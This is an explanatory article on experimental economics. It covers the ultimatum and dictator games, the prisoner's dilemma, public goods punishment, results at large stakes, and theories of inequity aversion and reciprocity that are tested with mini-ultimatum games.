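# The ultimatum game and paying to punish: experiments on fairness, reciprocity and the prisoner's dilemma

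## The games and what self-interest predicts

The ultimatum game is a two-person bargaining game that economists and psychologists use to study fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. The players can't negotiate, and the game ends after the response. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, yet many people reject low offers. Economists call it costly punishment when people give up some of their own payoff to lower someone else's. People also do this in group games, where they pay to fine members who contributed too little. Researchers still disagree about whether the people who punish are also the people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation.

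The economist John Harsanyi first described the game in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (1961). He considered bargaining in which one side can commit in advance to a fixed demand, with a heavy penalty for abandoning it, and concluded that this player should demand as much as the rules allow. In the version that experimenters use, the proposer needs no penalty because the rules already make the offer final.

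### Reasoning backwards from the last move

In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide a sum of 10. The proposer offers the responder x, a whole number from 0 to 10. If the responder accepts, the responder gets x and the proposer gets 10 − x. If the responder rejects the offer, both get 0. Both players know these rules before they start.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then the one before it. The last decision here is the responder's. The economist James Andreoni goes through it offer by offer in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides. A money-maximising responder accepts an offer of 10 because the alternative is nothing. The same reasoning applies to an offer of 9 and to every offer down to 1. Only an offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent.

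A proposer who expects the responder to accept every positive offer has no reason to give away more than 1, and keeps 9. If the responder would also accept 0, despite gaining nothing either way, the proposer does better to offer 0 and keep all 10. The game therefore has two solutions, a split of 9 and 1 and a split of 10 and 0. The usual prediction, that the proposer offers the smallest positive amount or nothing, covers both.

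This prediction assumes more about the proposer than about the responder. The responder only has to know that 1 is more than 0, while the proposer has to guess what the responder will do. A proposer who offers 5 might therefore be perfectly selfish but doubt that a stranger would accept 1. However, a responder who understands the rules and rejects 2 in a game that will never be repeated cannot be maximising money.

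### The equal split and the empty threat

An equal split is also a Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, which for the proposer is just an offer and for the responder is an answer to each of the eleven possible offers.

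Suppose the responder plans to accept 5 or more and reject anything less. The proposer then earns nothing by offering 4, earns 4 by offering 6, and does best by offering 5, which earns 5. Given an offer of 5, the responder earns 5 by following the plan and could not earn more with any other. Neither player can gain by switching strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not depend on the number 5. Werner Güth, who ran the first ultimatum experiment, and Martin Kocher show in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that every possible division is the outcome of some equilibrium, in which the responder rejects anything less than their share of that division.

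These equilibria depend on a threat that a money-maximising responder wouldn't carry out. Threatening to reject less than 5 costs the responder nothing as long as the proposer gives in. But if the proposer offers 4, the responder has to choose between 4 and nothing, and will take the 4. A proposer who can work this out will ignore the threat. Andreoni calls such a threat "not credible".

In work published in 1965 and 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a refinement that rules out threats a player would not want to carry out. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards. In the ultimatum game, each of the eleven possible offers opens a subgame in which only the responder has a choice to make. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best replies in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Threats to reject an offer of 4 or 1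 fail this test, so in the remaining equilibrium the responder accepts every positive offer and the proposer offers the minimum.

Güth and Kocher reach the same conclusion by a different argument, using weak dominance. A plan that rejects an offer of 4 never earns more than an otherwise identical plan that accepts it, and it earns less if the offer is 4. Eliminating all such weakly dominated plans leaves only those that accept any positive offer.

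The responder's threat to reject any offer below 5 would work if the responder could make it binding beforehand and let the proposer know. This is commitment in the technical sense, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that will be against one's interest when the time comes. The responder has no way to do this in the standard game.

These predictions assume that each player's payoff is the money that player takes home. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), the economist Eric van Damme points out that game theory doesn't require this assumption. In the theory, players have preferences over whole outcomes, including what the other player gets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, equated payoffs with money to simplify. If a responder would rather see both players get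 nothing than take 2 while the proposer takes 8, then rejecting 2 is a best reply once the offer is made, so the threat to reject it is credible and consistent with subgame perfection. A rejection in a one-shot game is therefore evidence against the idea that people care only about their own money, but it doesn't show that they reason badly.

### Taking away the power to reject

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer because they want the responder to have the money or because they fear rejection. The dictator game separates these motives by removing the right to reject. One player divides the sum, and the other receives whatever the first gives. A money-maximising dictator keeps all 10.

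According to Andreoni, Robert Forsythe and colleagues used the dictator game because it removes the worry about rejection while leaving the prediction for selfish players the same. The dictator does not need the recipient's consent, so a gift cannot be an attempt to secure it. If the same kind of people offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, the difference is a rough measure of how much they fear rejection. The dictator game cannot show why responders reject offers, because the recipient never makes a choice.

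### The prisoner's dilemma, for two and for many

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In each cell below, the first number is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
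|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection pays more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The second player is in the same position, so two money-maximisers both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners invited to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs will do as long as the lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperators,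 mutual defectors and the lone cooperator, in that order.

This argument doesn't depend on threats, and neither player needs to predict what the other will do. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. Van Damme and colleagues stress the contrast with the ultimatum game, where any split is the outcome of some equilibrium. Selfish players there could in principle settle on an equal split, and neither would gain by departing from it alone. But if both players cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, either could gain 2 by defecting alone.

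Cooperating and rejecting an offer both cost the player money but have little else in common. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. This raises the other's payoff by 3 or 4 respectively, so their combined payoff increases. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 gives up 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 8, so the pair loses the entire 10. Güth and Kocher consider this the main difference between the games, because a wish for the largest total can explain cooperation in a dilemma, but a responder who rejects money "burns" it. Somebody who cared only about the total would always cooperate and never reject. Any theory that traces both acts to one disposition has to explain why the same person would pay to help the other player in one game and to harm them in the other.

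The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whether or not they paid in. In *The demand for punishment* (2006), the economist Jeffrey Carpenter used groups of four, gave each player 25 units, and returned 0.5 units to every member for each unit in the pot. A unit paid in therefore produced 2 units for the group but only half a unit for the person who paid it.

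With those numbers, four full contributors end up with 50 each, and four players who contribute nothing keep their 25. One free rider (a player who contributes nothing) among three full contributors gets 62.5, while the others get 37.5. A lone contributor is left with 12.5. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the two-person game. Carpenter states that for a dilemma to exist among n players, the return to each member on a unit contributed must lie between 1/n and 1. If it were below 1/n, the group as a whole would lose money on each contribution. If it were above 1, players would profit from their own contributions, so there would be no dilemma.

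Experimenters often add a second stage in which players see what others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players who care only about their own money won't punish, because punishing costs them money and they receive at most a small part of any later benefit. Like a responder's threat to reject an offer of 4, the threat to punish isn't credible, so it gives selfish players no reason to contribute.

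### Strangers, and answers given in advance

These predictions hold for a one-shot game, which two strangers play once and then have no further dealings. If the same two people met again tomorrow, a responder might reject 2 today to get 5 next time, which would be consistent with self-interest. Repetition also changes the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can answer defection with defection. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times, and Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that behaviour in such a series does not settle what would be rational in a single round.

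Anonymity removes other ways a rejection could benefit the player who makes it, such as through a reputation for toughness or a conversation in the corridor afterwards. In a typical arrangement, used in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2005), players dealt with one another only through a computer network, under subject numbers instead of names, and collected their earnings in closed envelopes. Each played 20 rounds with partners drawn at random, and never met the same partner more than twice. These games are only nearly one-shot, a compromise researchers accept because one decision per person is very little data. Carpenter likewise reshuffled his groups before every period, and claimed only that this controls "to some extent" for strategic reasons to punish.

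Even with many rounds, an experimenter who records only responses to real offers learns little about how responders treat offers that proposers seldom make. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking players what they would do for every possible move by the other player, before they learn the actual move. In an ultimatum game with a sum of 10, the responder answers "accept" or "reject" for each offer from 0 to 10, and the experimenter pays both players according to the answer for the real offer.

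A shorter version has the responder name a single number, the minimum acceptable offer. A responder who names 3 receives the offer if it is 3 or more, and otherwise both players get nothing. Güth and Kocher note that this assumes anyone who accepts 3 would also accept any higher offer. Responders therefore cannot indicate that they would accept 3 but reject 9 as too generous.

Self-interest predicts the same result when the responder commits to a minimum in advance, which the ordinary game does not allow. The proposer makes the offer without seeing the minimum, so a higher minimum cannot raise the offer. For a responder who cares only about money, naming 4 is never better than naming 1, and it is worse whenever the offer is 1, 2 or 3.

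### What a rejection costs

Responders who reject an offer are in effect paying to reduce the proposer's earnings. Carpenter defines the price of punishment as the amount a punisher must pay to remove one unit from the target. Rejecting an offer of x out of 10 costs the responder x and the proposer 10 − x, so the price is x / (10 − x).

| Offer | Cost to responder | Loss to proposer | Price per unit removed |
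|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The price of punishing a proposer by rejecting an offer depends on the share offered, not the size of the sum. Rejecting 2 out of 10 and rejecting 200 out of 1,000 both cost the responder 0.25 for each unit the proposer loses, although the second responder gives up a hundred times as much. An experiment can therefore vary price and stakes separately.

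In the ordinary game, the responder also can't punish by degrees, only by rejecting the whole division. Andreoni and colleagues built a variant that allows smaller punishments. The proposer names one division that applies to each of ten quarters, and the responder decides how many of the coins to divide. If the proposer offers 5 cents of each quarter, every coin left undivided costs the responder 5 cents and the proposer 20. The price of punishment is 0.25, the same as for rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10, but the responder can leave as few as one coin undivided or as many as all ten.

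Neither version can separate the price of punishing from the unfairness of the offer. A lower offer is both less fair and cheaper to punish, so if responders reject 1 more often than 4, they may be angrier or they may be responding to the lower price. In a public goods game, the experimenter can set the price independently of what the target did. Carpenter had his players face five prices in turn, ranging from 0.25 to 4 units spent for each unit taken away from the target.

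## The first ultimatum experiment, its repetitions and games for large sums

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Twenty-one pairs of players each divided a sum of 4 to 10 German marks. Güth and Kocher recall that Güth wanted to start from the simplest bargaining situation he could find. People in earlier experiments had usually bargained face to face, so physical attraction or an old acquaintance could affect the outcome, and he wanted to exclude such influences.

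The proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and seven of the 21 offered half. When the players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*.

Later accounts disagree about how many responders rejected. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, mention one rejected offer in the first week, of 1.20 marks out of 4, but also list a rejection rate of 9.52%, which is two out of 21. Falk puts the second week's rejections at five, but his table for both weeks gives a rate of 19% over 42 games, or eight rejections, and classes 88% of them, or seven, as costing the responder money. His table and the 9.52% rate are consistent if two responders rejected in the first week, one of them an offer of nothing, and six in the second.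 The rejection rate would then have risen from about 10% to 29% as offers fell. These numbers are small, but money-maximising responders would have accepted every positive offer.

The same paper contains a second, little-remembered game. The proposer sorted five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the responder chose one, leaving the other for the proposer. Every chip was worth 2 to the proposer, while the responder got 2 for a black chip and 1 for a white one. A selfish proposer separates the colours, so the responder can earn 10 from the black pile or 9 from the white. A responder who takes the black pile leaves the proposer with 18. Taking the white pile instead costs the responder 1 and cuts the proposer's earnings by 8, to 10. The price of punishment is therefore 0.125 for each unit the proposer loses, about the same as for rejecting an offer of 1 out of 10.

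Yet van Damme and colleagues point out that the selfish prediction did much better in the chip game than in the ultimatum game. A low price was therefore not enough to make people punish. Van Damme suggests two reasons for the difference. Players have to do some arithmetic before they notice that the division is unfair, and they may be more willing to accept the result of dividing and choosing because they know the procedure from ordinary life.

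### A reply from game theorists

In 1985 the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that Güth's result did not discredit game theory as a guide to bargaining. Their players had two chances to agree on how to divide 100 pence. If the responder rejected the first offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the responder made a counter-offer, which the first player could accept or reject. Backward induction starts from that counter-offer. A money-maximising first player would then accept 1 penny, so the responder can get 24 pence by rejecting the first offer. An opening offer of 25 pence is therefore enough for immediate agreement, and the first player keeps 75.

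The most common opening offer was 50 pence, and responders rejected 15% of opening offers. The experimenters then invited the responders to play again and make the opening offer themselves, and the most common offer fell to 25 pence. They concluded that people do reason backwards once they have a little experience. They had also replicated Güth's result in the one-stage ultimatum game, but according to van Damme and colleagues, the journal shortened the article so much that the replication ended up in a footnote.

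Falk lists three problems with the conclusion. The instructions told players that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. A split of 75 and 25 is also much more equal than predicted for the ultimatum game, so players may have offered 25 because they found that split tolerable. Finally, the responders expected to take a turn in the stronger position, so a hard bargain in the second game may have seemed fair.

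Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested the second objection in 1988 by changing how fast the sum shrank. In one version a tenth of it survived a rejection, so theory predicted that the first player would offer about 10%. In the other, nine tenths survived, and the predicted offer was about 90%. Players played twice, switching roles and opponents after the first game. The average offer in the first version was 24% the first time and 33% the second. In the other version, the averages were 30% and 41%. With experience, both groups made offers closer to an equal split, which in the first version was further from the prediction.

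Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth followed in 1989 with a larger set of games over $30, in which each person played ten rounds against different opponents. They varied each player's loss from delay separately. In a two-stage game, only the responder's loss should matter, because it determines what the responder could get by rejecting the first offer. When money kept 40% of its value after the delay for both players, offers converged on the predicted 40%. When it kept 60% of its value for the first player and 40% for the responder, the prediction was the same, but offers stayed close to half.

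Their most striking result was that in 81% of rejections, the responder then asked for less than the offer they had just rejected. Falk gives 75% as the corresponding figure for Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's own players. A responder who rejects $10 when the remaining money is worth only $12 to them can come out ahead only by claiming more than $10 of it. These responders instead gave up money for a better share relative to the other player, as responders do in the ultimatum game, even in the experiment that was supposed to show selfish backward reasoning.

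### Seventy-five results together

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. They included only experiments with real money and the standard rules, and treated each group of players in one place as a single result. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Across groups, average offers ranged from 26% to 58% and rejection rates from 0% to 40%. Offers within experiments bunch together. In a table of 875 offers from several well-known studies, Falk counts 71% between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% below 20%.

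The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where responders named a minimum acceptable offer beforehand than in those where they answered a real offer, after allowing for the size of the offer and of the sum being divided. Güth and Tietz had suggested that answering in advance makes people think more about fairness, but the two groups of experiments may also have differed in other ways. Whether the players studied economics made no measurable difference.

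Across experiments, the rejection rate was about half a percentage point lower for each extra percentage point in the average offer. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance rates approach zero quite quickly when offers fall below a fifth of the sum. The relationship between averages would imply that responders reject only about 26% of offers of a fifth. It is misleading for such low offers because an average offer of 40% doesn't show the few very low offers that responders mostly reject.

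The equal split is popular partly because neither player in the standard experiment has done anything to earn the money. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly anyone then divided the sum equally, and offers were around a third, in line with what each side had paid. Players seem to have thought that shares should match claims, which meant half each when neither had a better claim.

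### What players learn from repetition

If rejections were beginners' mistakes, they should become rarer with practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, about half of inexperienced players defect, but more than 90% do after ten games against new opponents, according to van Damme and colleagues. In the ultimatum game, proposers learn a little. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that first-time offers are about 3 percentage points higher than those in experiments with repeated play.

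*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to reject low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous proposer had been more generous. Cooper and Dutcher compared several explanations and found that a wish to repay kind and unkind treatment fit these patterns better than gradual learning about which choices earn more money.

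Some economists think ten or twenty rounds are too few to tell. Binmore, Roth and Larry Samuelson, with van Damme and colleagues, describe a computer simulation of two large populations dividing $40, in which strategies that earned more became more common. The populations started close to a split of $7 for the proposer and $33 for the responder, and barely moved for about 6,000 rounds. Within a few hundred more rounds they shifted to $30 for the proposer and $10 for the responder, and stayed there. By then, a responder who would reject anything under $10 earned as much as one who would accept $1, because nobody offered less than $10. A habit of rejecting low offers can therefore persist as long as such offers are rare.

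This explains why selfish players might take a very long time to reach the predicted outcome, but not why real responders became more inclined to reject low offers when they could see each time what it cost them. Cooper and Dutcher's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejecting offers is a habit from everyday life that people lose once they understand the game.

### The offer that earns the most

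A selfish proposer who knows how often responders reject each offer can work out which offer earns the most on average. If a proportion p(x) of responders accept an offer of x out of 10, the proposer's average income is (10 − x) × p(x). Nearly everyone accepts half, so offering half earns the proposer about 5. A lower offer is worth making only if responders accept it often enough to raise the average above that.

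| Offer out of 10 | Proposer's income if accepted | Rejection rate at which it earns no more than an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 17% |
| 3 | 7 | 29% |
| 2 | 8 | 38% |
| 1 | 9 | 44% |

In the first week of the 1982 experiment, proposers asked for 63% of the sum on average, and 19 of 21 responders accepted, so proposers earned roughly 57% of the sum on average. In the second week they asked for 68%, and if six responders rejected, proposers earned roughly 49%. A proposer who always offered half would have made 50%. Of these three offers, about 37% therefore earned the most and about 32% the least. The estimates of 57% and 49% are probably a little high, since responders are more likely to reject offers below the average, but the proposers clearly gained nothing by becoming greedier.

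Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Güth and Kocher conclude that proposers earn the most by offering either an equal split or around 40%. Roth and colleagues published a comparison of four countries in 1991. In each country, the most common offer was the one that maximised proposers' average income, given how responders there behaved. The typical offer is therefore close to what a well-informed selfish proposer would make, so its size does not show that proposers care about fairness.

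### Generosity and fear of rejection

In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject, using sums of $5 and $10. In the ultimatum game, 82% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and nobody offered less than 20%. In the dictator game, players most often gave nothing, although a second cluster gave half. When players only said what they would do, with no real money at stake, they were about as generous in one game as in the other.

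Dictators give 28.3% of the sum on average, according to a 2011 survey by Christoph Engel cited in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). Ultimatum proposers offer about 40%, so the fear of rejection would account for about 12 percentage points, less than a third of the usual offer. But few people behave like this average. In Engel's survey, 36% of dictators gave nothing. If such people offer 40% in an ultimatum game, they do so only because the responder can reject the offer.

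Even the 28% may overstate generosity, because some dictators may give partly to avoid looking greedy. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues assured dictators that the experimenter could not see what any individual had given, about 70% gave nothing and almost nobody gave more than 30%, Falk reports.

*Social preferences across different populations* (2017) compared 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results and found that the less economically developed the country, the weaker the evidence that people make different offers in the two games.

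### Offers when the sum is large

Rejecting 2 marks out of 10 means giving up very little money, so sceptics wondered whether people would still do it when the sums were large. Experimenters have mostly tested this in countries where a research budget buys more. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia with 5,000, 40,000 and 200,000 rupiah, or about $2.50, $20 and $100. The largest sum was three times what the average participant spent in a month. Robert Slonim and Roth used 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns in Slovakia, where the hourly wage was about 60 crowns. In the United States, Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith compared $10 with $100.

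The table below draws on Falk's figures for two sums from each experiment. Low offers are those under 20%, or under 25% in Slovakia.

| Country | Sums compared | Offers of 40% to half | Low offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 and 200,000 rupiah | 66% and 57% | 0% and 5% |
| Slovakia | 60 and 1,500 crowns | 75% and 69% | 0.4% and 8% |
| United States | $10 and $100 | 83% and 74% | 0% and 4% |

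In each country, somewhat fewer proposers made near-equal offers at the higher sum and a few more made very low ones, but most still offered 40% or more. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at different stakes. Average offers differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.14. Multiplying the stakes by a larger factor hardly changed this difference.

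In the dictator game the same calculation over 18 comparisons gave 0.14, so people gave away a slightly smaller share when more money was at stake. Larney and colleagues had expected this difference between the games. In the ultimatum game, a larger sum means the proposer gives up more money by splitting it equally, but also loses more if the offer is rejected. A proposer with $100 who offers $20 risks losing $80, so a cautious person may prefer to keep offering half. However, the evidence for a difference between the games is weak, because the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

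### Do people still reject?

Larney and colleagues did not look at responders, whose choices are the real test of whether people will pay to punish when punishing is expensive. Cameron found that responders became more willing to accept a given percentage as the sum increased. Falk describes a 1995 draft of Cameron's study as finding no such effect, so the pattern cannot have been very strong. Oosterbeek and colleagues found the same tendency as Cameron across all the experiments they pooled. The rejection rate was about 1 percentage point lower when the sum was larger by 1% of a country's yearly income per person, the same difference as when the proposer offered 2 percentage points more of the sum.

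Responders still rejected some offers in these experiments. Some of Hoffman, McCabe and Smith's responders rejected as much as $30 out of $100. In the three Slovak results pooled by Oosterbeek and colleagues, the average offer was 43% and the average rejection rate was 13%, not far below the rate for all countries.

All these experiments are limited by how few low offers responders received. In Slovakia, only one of the 240 offers at the lowest stakes was low (0.4%), as were 20 of the 250 at the highest stakes (8%). In Indonesia, about two of fewer than 40 offers were low (5%). If proposers expect low offers to be rejected and avoid making them, an experimenter may see a steady overall rejection rate without learning how responders would react to being offered a tenth of a large sum.

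Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed an experiment in north-east India to produce many low offers. The sums were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or from $0.41 to $410. A day's wage was around 100 rupees, so the largest sum was worth about 200 days' work. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage, and the rejection rate approached zero.

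For a given share, each rupee the proposer loses costs the responder the same amount at every sum, so this price cannot explain the decline in rejections. But a responder who rejects a fifth gives up 4 rupees at the lowest stakes, less than half an hour's pay, and 4,000 rupees at the highest, or 40 days' pay. People who would spend a little to punish an unfair proposer were not willing to spend that much, even though the proposer would also lose a thousand times more.

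The experimenters in India obtained their low offers after telling proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. The offers therefore don't show what proposers would do unprompted. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had given a similar prompt when they asked players to maximise their winnings. Larney and colleagues' estimate of how much offers fell with the stakes in India, 0.27 on their scale, is also imprecise, with a range from −0.09 to 0.62.

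The objection is weaker against the finding about responders. If they did not know about the advice, it could not have affected how they responded to a given offer. If they did know, they may have blamed the proposer less for a low offer or taken the hint that accepting was sensible, and so rejected less often. But as long as proposers got the same advice at every sum, this would lower the rejection rate at 20 rupees as well as at 20,000, and would not by itself explain the decline between them. For that, the advice would have to be more persuasive when there was more money to lose. That is possible, and repeating the experiment at the same stakes without the advice would settle it. Until then, the Indian experiment is good evidence that responders reject less often when rejecting costs them more, but weaker evidence that they would almost never reject at 40 weeks' wages under ordinary instructions.

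## The same offer with different alternatives

A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 may dislike having less than the proposer, or may want to punish the proposer for choosing that division. In the ordinary ultimatum game, both motives lead to the same rejection. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) separated the two motives with the mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between only two divisions.

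One of the two divisions was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0, or a second 8/2, and in this last version the proposer had no real choice. The same responders played all four versions and used the strategy method, stating in advance how they would respond to each division.

When the alternative was 5/5, 44% of responders rejected 8/2. The rate fell to 27% when the alternative was 2/8, to 18% when there was no alternative, and to 9% when the proposer could have chosen 10/0. The price of punishment was 0.25 in every version, so it cannot explain these differences.

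James Cox and Cary Deck ran a similar game in which 21% of responders rejected an unequal split and 4.5% rejected an equal one, according to EconPort, a website for teaching economics with experiments. Responders have no obvious reason to reject an equal split, so a few percent of them probably reject offers by mistake in these games. The 9% who rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0 may therefore include few people who thought the offer unfair.

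### A dislike of unequal payoffs

The best-known theory of rejections leaves the proposer's alternatives out altogether. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed that some people are selfish and that others are inequity averse, meaning that they dislike unequal payoffs, whatever caused them. In a game for two, a player who gets x while the other gets y has the utility

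U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The first term is the player's own money, the second is a loss for being behind, and the third is a loss for being ahead. Only one of the losses can apply at a time. The numbers α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how much each kind of inequality bothers the player, and they differ from person to person.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1. A richer player with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer player. With a β of 1, the richer player would be willing to throw a dollar away to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

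To find out which offers a responder accepts, let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, which is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 1 − s and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, so the responder's utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If the responder rejects, both get nothing and the utility is 0. The responder therefore accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

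With an α of 0.5, the lowest acceptable share is 0.5 / 2, or a quarter. With an α of 1, it is a third. Both responders would reject 8/2, because rejecting is worth 0 while accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to the first and 2 − 6 = −4 to the second. Anyone with an α above one third rejects 8/2. The lowest acceptable share rises toward half as α increases but never reaches it, and responders accept every offer of half or more. A responder offered more than half could restore equality only by rejecting, which destroys the whole sum, and that is never worth it with a β below 1.

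α also determines how much a person will pay to punish. Somebody who is behind will give up one unit if this takes at least (1 + α) / α units from the person ahead, so they will pay at most α / (1 + α) for each unit taken away. If α is 1, this maximum is 0.5, which is also the price of rejecting an offer of a third of the sum.

In this model, proposers whose β is above 0.5 offer half even without the threat of rejection. The others offer only as much as they need to avoid rejection. The dictator game has no such threat, so the model predicts that people give either half or nothing. Many give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this failure. They suggest that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster than the lead itself, which would make intermediate gifts possible.

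The model was meant to explain why people who insist on fairness in one game accept very unequal results in another. In 1991 Roth and colleagues also had nine proposers compete to make an offer to a single responder, who could accept or reject the highest one. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Inequity-averse proposers have no way to prevent this. If one of them holds out for an equal split, another will outbid them, leaving them with nothing and still behind the responder. They do better to raise their offer, as a selfish proposer would.

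Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a similar theory in 2000. In their version, people care about their own money and how it compares with the group's average, not with each other player's money. With two players, the theories differ little. In a larger group, as Fehr and Schmidt point out, a contributor who has fallen below the average because of one free rider can close the gap just as well by punishing a fellow contributor. Bolton and Ockenfels's theory therefore can't explain why people single out the free rider.

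Neither theory can explain the mini-ultimatum results. The threshold α / (1 + 2α) depends on the offer and on the responder, but not on what else the proposer could have done, so a responder who rejects 8/2 in one version should reject it in all four. Some mixture of responders could produce almost any single rejection rate, including 9% or 44%, but the rate should be the same in every version. This is also true in Bolton and Ockenfels's theory, because the responder's share is always a fifth.

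Fehr and Schmidt partly anticipated this. They wrote that α need not measure a dislike of inequality as such. People who want to punish bad intentions will behave as if they dislike being behind, because people with bad intentions usually make unequal offers. In that case α could differ between offers chosen by a person and those made by a machine, but it should be constant across games where people choose for themselves. The mini-ultimatum game contradicts this weaker claim too. Proposers had a real choice when the alternative was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, yet the rejection rates for the same offer were 44%, 27% and 9%.

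### Judging an act by what else was possible

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, based his theory on intentions instead. In it, people want to respond to kindness with kindness and to harm with harm, which economists call positive and negative reciprocity. People judge how kind an act was by comparing what the other person meant them to have with the midpoint between the most and the least that person could have given them, leaving out options that would have been worse for everybody.

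This means the calculation has to include beliefs as well as money. A proposer who offers 2 and expects the responder to accept intends to give the responder 2 and keep 8. If the same proposer expected a rejection, the offer would not be an attempt to keep 8. The responder has to guess what the proposer expected, so the responder's utility depends on a belief about the proposer's belief. In equilibrium, all these beliefs have to be correct.

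Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept. If the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the responder could have received 5 or 2, so the midpoint is 3.5 and an offer of 2 falls short by 1.5. If the alternative is 2/8, the midpoint is 5 and the shortfall is 3. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, who extended Rabin's theory to games in which players move in turn, use this shortfall to measure unkindness. Their version predicts more rejections when the alternative is 2/8 than when it is 5/5, but the opposite happened. Rabin divides the shortfall by the distance between the responder's highest and lowest possible payoffs. This gives one half in both cases (1.5/3 and 3/6), so 8/2 should seem equally unkind in both. With either measure, 8/2 is neutral when there is no alternative and kind when the alternative is 10/0, so nobody should reject it in those cases.

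In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine someone dividing 10 Swiss francs with them and to rate how kind each division was, from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). The students rated 8/2 at −71 on average when the other person could also have chosen 5/5 or 2/8. The average was −48 when the only alternative was 2/8, −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when all the alternatives were worse for the student. The ratings fall in the same order as the rejection rates, although these students had no money at stake and no offer to reject.

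The ratings also suggest why the midpoint fails. A proposer who chooses 8/2 over 5/5 has passed up the chance to make a reasonable offer, while one who chooses 8/2 over 2/8 has only declined to take the small share, and most people don't think anyone owes a stranger the larger one.

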